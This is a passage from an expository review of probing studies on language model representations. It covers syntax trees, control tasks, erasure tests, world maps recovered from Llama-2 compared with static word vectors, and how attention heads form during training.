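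Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations contain such trees in the form of distances. Their probe is a single matrix B, which transforms the activations. The squared distance between words i and j is then

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B to make this number match the count of links between the two words, over all pairs of words in newspaper sentences that people parsed by hand.

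Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose three words all depend on the same verb. Each is one link from the verb and two from the others. With ordinary distances, any two of the three would have to be on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for all three pairs. With squared distances, the verb can sit at the origin and the others at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each is then at squared distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the others, which matches the number of links. The same method works for any tree if each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

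To recover a tree for a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard method, starts with one word and repeatedly adds the unconnected word closest to any word already connected. Suppose the squared distances in "dog bites man" are 1.1 between *dog* and *bites*, 0.9 between *bites* and *man*, and 2.2 between *dog* and *man*. Starting from *dog*, the algorithm adds *bites* and then links *man* to *bites*.

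Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth from the squared length of Bh. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root of the tree, which is usually the main verb. The table gives the percentage of links and root words that the two probes found.

| Source of the tree | Links | Root words |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
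| Those vectors averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo was a recurrent model that preceded BERT. The first row uses no model or probe. It simply links each word to the next, which is right for almost half of all links, so word order alone reveals much of the tree. The untrained layer had the same size and design as ELMo's but random weights, so it is the fair comparison for ELMo. Training added about 17 points. The study had no untrained BERT, which makes BERT's lead harder to interpret.

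Restricting B to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of BERT-large's 1,024, barely reduced accuracy, so the trees took up only a small part of the model's representation space. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt also shows a few sentences in which plural nouns come between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in the tree, and mostly did so even when the verb was wrongly plural, so it was not just pairing words that match in number.

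*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a later study that extended the method to multilingual BERT. One linear probe recovered tree distances in every language tested, although neither the model nor the probe was trained on labelled trees for all of them. This suggests that the model stores sentence structure in much the same way across languages, which is the kind of reuse that a concept requires.

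However, even a perfect score on the structural probe would not show that the model represents who bites whom in "dog bites man". The correct tree is the same for "man bites dog" because, in both sentences, each noun is one link from *bites* and two from the other noun, and both nouns have the same depth. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances were meant to capture only the presence of a link, not its type or direction.

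Ordinary linear probes can test for this directly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained separate probes to identify a sentence's subject, verb and object. The probes were highly accurate, including on a large language model's activation at the full stop. In the toy model with one masked layer, the full stop had the same vector in both sentences about the dog and the man.

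### Did the model learn it, or the probe?

A large enough probe could work out the parts of speech from the text itself, so it could also do so from any activations that preserve the text. Activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They can only make that information easier to extract, so a probing study needs some way to measure how much work the probe did.

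Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can solve only by memorizing. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. *Ran* might always count as an adjective, for example. A probe that does well on these labels could also have memorized the real ones. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

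selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real labels. But the large network learned the random labels nearly as well, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The problem was worse for dependency links, where a network with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of those produced by random rules, such as "always link this word to the last word in the sentence".

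Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher on accuracy because it makes the word easier to identify.

Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents them as the baseline for interpreting probe accuracy. But they rest on the questionable assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only what the probe learns. The labels depend on which word is present, and activations usually contain that information, so a good score on them partly reflects the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt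 to get the label from the language model itself. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Another approach is to measure how quickly a probe learns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine sending someone the labels in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes one way to calculate the length of this message. The probe predicts each label in turn, pays a cost that depends on how surprising the right answer was, and then learns from it. If θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's weights after the first t − 1 labels, the total is

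−Σ log₂ p(yₜ | hₜ, θₜ₋₁)

For example, take 1,000 words with two equally common labels. Suppose the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.5 until it learns the pattern, and 0.9 afterwards. Encoding each label takes one bit before that point and about 0.15 bits after it. If the probe learns the pattern after 100 words, the total is about 237 bits. If it needs 800 words, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much clearer in the activations in the first case. Voita and Titov found this measure more informative and more stable than the scores of standard probes.

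### Untrained networks

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one tests whether training contributed to the score. Random networks do surprisingly well. They match trained models in some cases, which *EigenNoise* (2022) cites as a reason to prefer description length to accuracy.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a linear probe can score well even on an untrained network. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in many ways, and a linear probe can combine enough of these mixtures to approximate almost any smooth property of the input. In a simulation where the input depended on two hidden numbers, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with only about 100 outputs.

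They then tested real models, which process images rather than text. A linear probe on the activations of one model, DINOv3, predicted the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes, explaining 88% of the variation. For an untrained copy, the probe explained 33%, or 66% with better settings. Training therefore improved the score, but by less than the comparison with the untuned probe suggested.

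Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the activations from the positions. The positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained one's. The probe could therefore score highly even if most of the model's activity had no linear relation to the positions. When they trained the probe on scenes in one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

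These extra tests also have limits. A model might use a feature that accounts for little of its overall activity, and the backwards test would give that feature a low score. Kutluozen and colleagues say the tests would work unchanged on language models, but haven't tried this.

### When something simpler explains the score

Even if training produced the information, it may not be what the researchers meant to test for. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels *walk* a verb because it recognizes the word, without using its role in the sentence. Keeping the test words out of the training data, as Diera and Scherp did, prevents this.

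Distance can also mislead probes for grammar, because many grammatical links join neighbouring words. A probe that did well only on short links would mostly be detecting word order. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much structural probes depend on the distance between two words, their depth in the syntax tree and their predictability. Similarly, grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe for grammaticality might just detect probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a separate probe for probability as a comparison, and also tests its grammar probes on collections of sentences they weren't trained on. Probes trained on a standard set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were 99% accurate on a new, artificial set.

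A probe's score can also reflect an activation's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run would rescue the answer. Activations from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

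A more general test is to try the prediction without the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model only if it beats two baselines. One always guesses the most common answer, and the other is a classifier that sees only which words and pairs of words appear in the question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a classifier used eleven simple features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences, to detect failures. Adding a probe's score raised the classifier's AUROC by a statistically reliable but small 0.034 to 0.041. The probe's score alone would not have shown how much could already be predicted from the text.

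### When the model ignores what the probe finds

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. The RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences, for example, seemed to contain information about grammatical number that it didn't use to choose verbs.

One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its predictions of missing words. They found no correlation between how well an ordinary probe detected a property and how much BERT needed it for those predictions, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what a model relies on.

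If the property is a direction, erasing it is simple. Let w be the direction that a linear probe found, scaled to length 1. The new activation is

h − (w·h)w

Erasing the probe's direction w subtracts the part of the activation that points along w and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The probe then gives every activation the same score, so the score carries no information about the property. A new probe might still detect the property along another direction. Researchers can erase that direction too and repeat until linear probes fail.

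Erasure has given clearer results for grammatical number. Millière and Buckner see the erasure experiment by Karim Lasri and colleagues as strong evidence that the model uses information about number for subject–verb agreement.

Erasure can also mislead. Removing any direction may damage a model a little, so a fair test compares the effect with that of removing random directions. If *singular* and *short sentence* tend to occur together in the data, erasing one may remove some of the other. Linear erasure can also leave behind information that a linear probe can't detect but a later layer can use, so a model whose behaviour doesn't change may still be using the property.

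Diera and Scherp changed features inside their models and found that, in Llama 3.1, this reliably changed which relation the probe predicted. But they measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's own predictions, and they don't claim that the model uses those features to predict the next token. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can test whether it does if researchers measure the model's output.

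### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the researchers looked. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls such a result weak evidence of absence. The information might be in another layer, at another token or in another form.

When a probe fails, the information might still be present in a different form. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, but probes trained to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. The model represented whose stones they were relative to that player, rather than their colour. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A model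 can store ownership and whose turn it is as two directions, but no single flat boundary separates the combinations that make a stone black from those that make it white.

Linguists disagree about how to draw dependency trees, such as whether a preposition depends on its noun or the other way round. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, BERT's structural probe scores were higher in most languages under one scheme than under another. A low score may therefore mean that the model organizes sentences differently from the people who labelled them. Researchers can also allow for curved representations, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) does, but a more flexible probe again raises the question of how much the probe itself learned.

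Probes that single out a few neurons may miss others that contain the same information. To keep the number small, these probes often use a method that picks arbitrarily among neurons whose activity is correlated, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out.

Probing results also depend on model size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) probed 25 models on 67 sets of sentences, each testing one point of English grammar. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Pythia-14m may not have learned the rest of the grammar, or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

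When a probe fails to find information, the model's behaviour can help show whether the information is absent or the probe missed it. If a model reliably prefers *are* to *is* after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", even with unfamiliar nouns, it must have some information about number when it predicts the verb, whether or not a probe finds it. If it chooses no better than chance and several kinds of probe also fail at every layer, absence is the more likely explanation.

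## What probes find about meaning in models trained on text

Probes can recover a rough world map and a rough timeline from language models trained only on text. They can also recover much of both from simple word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other. This structure must therefore already be in the text, so finding it inside a model doesn't show that the model has a concept of a place or a date. For relations between words, probes detect opposites easily but are less successful at identifying which of two words is more general.

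### Colours, directions and changing situations

Gurnee and Tegmark, who extracted the world map, cite three of its smaller predecessors in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023).

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in models such as BERT with the arrangement of the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched better than chance would predict, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

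Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) used a prompt to show models what *left* means in a small grid written out as text, then tested whether they could use *right* correctly in a similar grid. They did the same with colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 correctly used several words that the prompt had not taught. The experiment tested the models' answers and used no probe, so it is evidence that GPT-3 could apply what it had learned about how these words relate to each other.

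Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) gave BART and T5 short texts in which a situation changes as the text goes on, for example when someone pours liquid from one beaker into another. A linear probe on the models' activations could read an object's current state, such as whether a beaker was empty.

Of the three results, this one is the hardest to explain by which words occur together. Suppose someone fills a beaker and then empties it. If we swap the two steps, the words stay the same but the beaker ends up full. An average of word vectors would be identical in both cases, so a probe that gets both right must rely on something the model computed from the order. For many texts, though, a shortcut such as checking which verb came last might still be enough.

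### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark gave the Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places, or the year a person died, a work was released or a headline was published. The table gives R² on names the probes hadn't seen in training. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores about 0.

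| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes worse, which suggests that the information is mostly encoded linearly. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores, so the representation is not completely stable across contexts.

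Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict a place's approximate coordinates even if the model represented only which country the place is in. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre from its training labels and assign them to every town in that country.

To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and used the probe to predict its location. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space, because directions for larger regions could produce the same result.

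They also found single neurons whose activation correlates with place or time. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed this neuron at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". In every case they tried, some values changed the next digit the model predicted. This is some evidence that the model uses the information, though the experiment involved only one neuron and one kind of sentence.

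### The same map from word vectors

Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a static vector, the same in every sentence, based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. These methods have no attention layers, and averaging the vectors of a multi-word name discards the order of its words.

In 2009, long before Llama-2, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics, and studies in 2015 and 2017 predicted coordinates from Word2Vec. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and got fairly weak correlations, and that Liétard's largest model was hundreds of times smaller than theirs. But they did not test word vectors on their own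 data.

Barenholtz (2026) did so in *World Properties without World Models*, using their lists of places and historical figures, their division into training and test names, and the same kind of probe. He also reproduced their Llama-2 7B scores almost exactly. The table shows his results for the names that all the methods cover.

| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Typical error | Year of death, R² | Typical error |
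|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8B parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7B parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

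The typical error is the median, so half the predictions are closer than this. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, but Wikipedia2Vec also has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The probe is therefore given each town's identity, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. The list of places also came from Wikipedia. For these reasons, Barenholtz treats the Wikipedia2Vec vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

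The word vectors probably succeed because places in the same region share vocabulary. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in a given direction. British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising* were most similar to the names of eastern places, American universities to western ones, and *dengue* and *Madagascar* to southern ones.

R² also overstates how accurate the maps are. Placing every town at the average position of its true country, without using the model, gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. A high score therefore mostly shows that the probe can tell which country a place is in. Similarly, knowing only the century in which someone died gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the list covers nearly 2,800 years.

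### What the language models add

The language models still did better than word vectors in several ways. Llama-2's typical error in locating places was less than a third of the article vectors' error. Pythia's was about half the article vectors' error, although the two had about the same R². Large errors count heavily in R², so Pythia must have located most places more accurately than the article vectors did but made larger errors on some.

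Much of the models' advantage comes from their layers, not just their vocabulary. On a slightly larger set of test names, Llama-2's embedding of a name's last token, before any attention, gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens raised these to only 0.53 and 0.60. After 24 layers, both were 0.88.

Barenholtz argues that the improvement comes mostly from better sorting by country and century. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, and its longitudes at 0.23. GloVe's correlations were close to zero.

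Another of his experiments is more favourable to Llama-2. He removed everything in its activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe could no longer place towns on a world map, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The model therefore contained more local geography than the original probe had picked up, presumably because predicting the country correctly reduced that probe's error most. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Simple word associations do not explain this remainder, though richer ones than GloVe's might.

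When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, predictions from both static word vectors and language models were worse than always guessing the average. This is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's success with missing countries, since a missing country still has neighbours in the training data. For missing periods of history, the two language models did slightly better than guessing the average (R² of 0.11 and 0.19), while the static word vectors did worse.

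His largest model, from 2023, had 7 billion parameters. In the original study, scores rose with model size, most clearly for New York City, so larger models may have finer maps.

### Emotions and pain

The same objection applies to claims about feelings. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show which emotion a character in a story feels. To keep the directions from detecting only emotion words, they told the model writing the stories never to name the emotion. But a story about a desperate man may still mention his arrest, his lost job and his wife leaving him. Words for such events often appear near *desperate*, so the directions may be detecting those words instead of the emotion.

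The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used stories about twelve emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. Methods using averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Banning the emotion's name from the stories therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

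For pain, the language models had a clearer advantage. In a study of 25 models, probes separated sentences about pain from similar sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences but barely separated pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71). All 25 models reportedly made that distinction.

### Why co-occurrence produces circles and maps

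Word statistics don't just happen to contain maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes mathematically. For each pair of words, they start from a score that is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs. The score is positive if the two words occur near each other more often than they would by chance. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect fit vectors so that their dot products match these scores.

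The key assumption is that the score for two words on a continuum depends only on how far apart they are on it. For example, *March* and *April* occur together about as often, relative to chance, as *August* and *September*. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes real text well.

A made-up example with the four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Say that each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. The average score is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and these vectors have exactly those dot products:

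- spring: (0.71, 0)
- summer: (0, 0.71)
- autumn: (−0.71, 0)
- winter: (0, −0.71)

The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the scores measure only how strongly pairs of words are associated.

With twelve months, the vectors consist of pairs of sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair forms the circle. Historical years don't repeat, so they form a rippled curve, from which a linear probe can recover the year. The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. Other researchers have found hues of the colour wheel arranged in a circle inside language models. The theory would explain this too if colour words have the same symmetry, which may be what Abdou and colleagues detected.

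Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence containing two months, and the circle remained in vectors of moderate length. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. For instance, *July* and *August* would both still occur near *heatwave*. The circle therefore comes from the whole vocabulary, and the seasons cause the pattern in the text.

### Why this leaves the question of concepts open

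A high probe score isn't enough to show that a system has a concept of latitude. A probe can also score high on a table of word vectors, but few people would say the table has the concept, because it stores stable vectors without combining them.

A language model may have a concept of latitude even if word statistics could have supplied the map, because where a representation came from doesn't limit what a system can do with it. Most people learned from words, not travel, that Mongolia is north of Thailand, and they can use this to work out which is colder or which way to fly. Probes on bare names don't test whether a model can use a place's position this way.

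Barenholtz suggests testing places whose names, and the words that usually appear near those names, suggest the wrong location. Moscow, Idaho, would be a good example. Averaged word vectors would probably put it much too close to Russia, so it would be informative if a language model did not.

A map recovered from text is also weak evidence that the words refer to real places. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional world of Middle-earth.

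### Word meaning before and after context

A transformer has static vectors of its own, the embeddings that enter the first layer. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested whether these embeddings already carry meaning or are little more than labels, with attention adding the meaning later. They sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters by proximity. They dismissed 74 clusters as uninteresting, mostly word fragments and symbols, and listed 67 in which the tokens clearly shared some aspect of meaning, such as family relations, clothing, smells or Halloween figures.

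Grindrod and Grindrod labelled the clusters by eye, which makes it easy to see themes that aren't there, so they also used people's ratings of words. For each cluster, they checked whether its mix of ratings was more unusual than in 100,000 random sets of the same size. Sixty clusters had unusual mixes of ratings for concreteness, and 27 for pleasantness. They acknowledge that a cluster might still have formed around some related property. But grammar and spelling alone are unlikely to explain these results, so the model apparently stores some meaning for each word before it processes the context.

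Attention then changes these vectors. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the change in 23 models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into others that emphasized, for example, the sensory properties of the thing named or the feelings it evokes. The difference between a word's activations in the neutral sentence and in one of the others shows how the context changes its vector.

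Each word moved in its own way, and the most important shared direction explained only 7–15% of the variation. But concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours moved less, although these correlations were modest (roughly 0.2 to 0.4).

Different models shared much of the pattern. Hu and colleagues could predict how a word would move in one model by looking at which words moved similarly in another, and their predictions were significantly better than a baseline. They conclude that the relations between concepts are stable, even though context moves each concept. This is close to the stability a reusable concept needs.

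They also report that co-occurrence statistics can't fully explain what the models share, and that scrambling the context makes the match between models collapse. The second finding suggests that the shared structure depends on word order. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect that overlap and is not independent evidence about the world.

A much smaller experiment shows how categories can arise from prediction. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland trained a one-layer transformer on 92 sentences about eight living things, such as "robin can fly". At first, the model relied almost entirely on the middle word, so after *can* it predicted what living things in general can do. Later it learned to use the first word too, through attention.

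Jones and McClelland trained a model on sentences from a diagram that sorted living things into categories. After training, the similarities between the model's eight embeddings had an average correlation of 0.73 with the corresponding similarities in ten large language models. The model recovered a hierarchy that its training text already contained, and eight items are too few to show much about the rest of a large model's vocabulary.

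### Similarity and other relations

Closeness between vectors is a poor guide to how two words are related. RoBERTa's clusters group *orange*, *chocolate*, *purple* and *tomato* together, a mix of colours and foods. Opposites are a harder case because words like *happy* and *sad* occur in many of the same contexts, so the distributional hypothesis predicts similar vectors for them, just as it does for synonyms.

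In Diera and Scherp's experiments, overall similarity was almost useless for telling synonyms from opposites in the middle layers, because nearly all pairs of words looked alike. Linear probes did much better. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers. Random guessing would get about 20%.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 65 | 68 | 91 |
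| Second word more specific (*dog*, *beagle*) | 55 | 59 | 80 |
| Synonyms | 46 | 50 | 72 |
| Second word more general (*dog*, *animal*) | 50 | 52 | 66 |
| Unrelated words | 49 | 62 | 86 |

Opposites were the easiest relation for all three models. Spelling may be part of the reason, since a prefix can show that two words are opposites, as in *happy* and *unhappy*. Diera and Scherp describe synonyms as the hardest relation, but in Llama 3.1 the average was lower for pairs whose second word is more general than the first.

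Unlike similarity, the relation "is a kind of" has a direction. A dog is a kind of animal, but an animal is not a kind of dog. Diera and Scherp tested whether a probe could read this direction by swapping the two words in a sentence and changing the correct label to match. A probe that read it reliably should have done equally well after the swap. For Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on pairs originally labelled "more general", and from 89% to 65% on those originally labelled "more specific". The model therefore represents the direction unevenly.

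An average of static word vectors would fail this test completely, because it is the same in either order. But a probe given the two static vectors side by side might succeed by learning that *animal* is a general word, whatever it is paired with. Such a probe would be a useful baseline for claims about hierarchies.

To see how the model stores these relations, Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. In Llama 3.1, they selected the 256 features that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding the "more general" features to sentences about unrelated words raised the share the probe labeled "more general" by 69 percentage points. Removing them from sentences that expressed the relation made the probe drop the correct label in only 35% of cases. For opposites, the figures were 79 points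 and 62%. This suggests that the model stores "more general" redundantly across many features, so the probe can often still detect the relation after some are removed.

The probes were also sensitive to wording. When Diera and Scherp replaced their training sentences with a new pattern, "A occurs with B", average accuracy in Llama 3.1 fell from 72% to 47%. Accuracy at the best layer stayed high, so they attribute the drop to the probes' calibration rather than a loss of information. Even so, a relation that a probe can read from only some sentences is a weaker candidate for a reusable concept.

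None of this shows whether models represent the relation "is a part of". RoBERTa's cluster of body parts includes both *legs* and *knee*, but this doesn't show that the model represents a knee as part of a leg. Jones and McClelland's model learned to complete "robin has" with parts such as feathers, but it could do this by associating each animal with certain words, without a general representation of parts that would also apply to wheels and cars.

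## What attention heads do

Many attention heads in trained transformers depend on word order. Some attend to the previous word, some to a grammatically related word, and some find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Other heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which the model can then express in another language. An attention weight shows only which position a head draws on, so researchers have to remove or replace the head's output to find out what the head does.

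### How training shapes attention

At the start of training, a head attends about equally to every token available to it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, then changes the attention scores. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, write out the gradient for a single score. Let Aⱼ be the current attention weight on token j, and let bⱼ be the rate at which the loss would fall if that token got more weight. One step changes the token's score in proportion to

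Aⱼ (bⱼ − Σₖ Aₖbₖ)

The sum is the average benefit over all tokens, weighted by the current attention. A token's score therefore rises if attending to it helps the prediction more than average, and falls if it helps less.

Suppose the model has to predict *fish* after "the pond contains". The three tokens each have a weight of 1/3, and the benefit b is 3 for *pond* and 0 for the other two. The average benefit is 1, so the score for *pond* rises by 1/3 × (3 − 1), or 0.67, and the other scores fall by 0.33 each. The head uses the same matrices to compute scores for all text, so the change also affects other sentences about ponds.

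Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, work out what many such steps add up to on natural text. They study the start of training in a transformer without feed-forward networks and keep only the largest term of each gradient. The model's weights then turn out to be combinations of three statistics of the training text:

- how often one token directly follows another, such as *balloon* after *red*
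- how similar the tokens before two words are, which groups words that can replace each other, such as *happy* and *sad*
- how often one token occurs anywhere before another, such as *pond* before *fish*

The query and key matrices combine these statistics to link a token to earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. The second statistic extends a link between two words to other words used in similar ways. The weights for relative position develop in the same way, so a head also learns which distances tend to be informative. The distributional hypothesis describes these regularities, but the first and third statistics also record which word came first.

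The theory also predicts the order in which the parts of the model learn. After s steps of size η, the matrix that produces the predictions has grown in proportion to sη, the value matrices to about (sη)²/2, and the query and key matrices to about (sη)⁴/8. While sη is small, the model mostly learns which token follows which, and attention changes last. This fits the formula for a single score, because every b is zero and no score changes until the values affect the prediction.

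Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. With small training steps, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. With steps ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model, the associations between tokens also matched the theory closely early in training, except in the first layer's attention. They diverged from it later, so the theory describes attention only early in training.

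*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a smaller case, in which a model has to predict the fourth token of a sequence and only the third is relevant. It shows that once the model has learned useful values, the gradient moves attention to the third token and away from the first two.

The formula for a single score also explains why some links take a long time to learn. The change in a token's score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If *the* had a weight of 0.98 in the example and the other two words had 0.01 each, the score for *pond* would rise by only 0.03, less than a twentieth as much as before. Zhao and Du argue that frequent local patterns capture attention early and leave almost no gradient for rarer, more distant links. In a small transformer trained on artificial computer code, attention first went mostly to symbols such as the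 equals sign. Accuracy rose sharply when attention later shifted to the variables needed for a calculation. Zhao and Du call the links between variables "semantics", but these links are dependencies within the code and don't connect it to anything outside. Their evidence comes mostly from code, where the correct links are known, and ordinary language may behave differently.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

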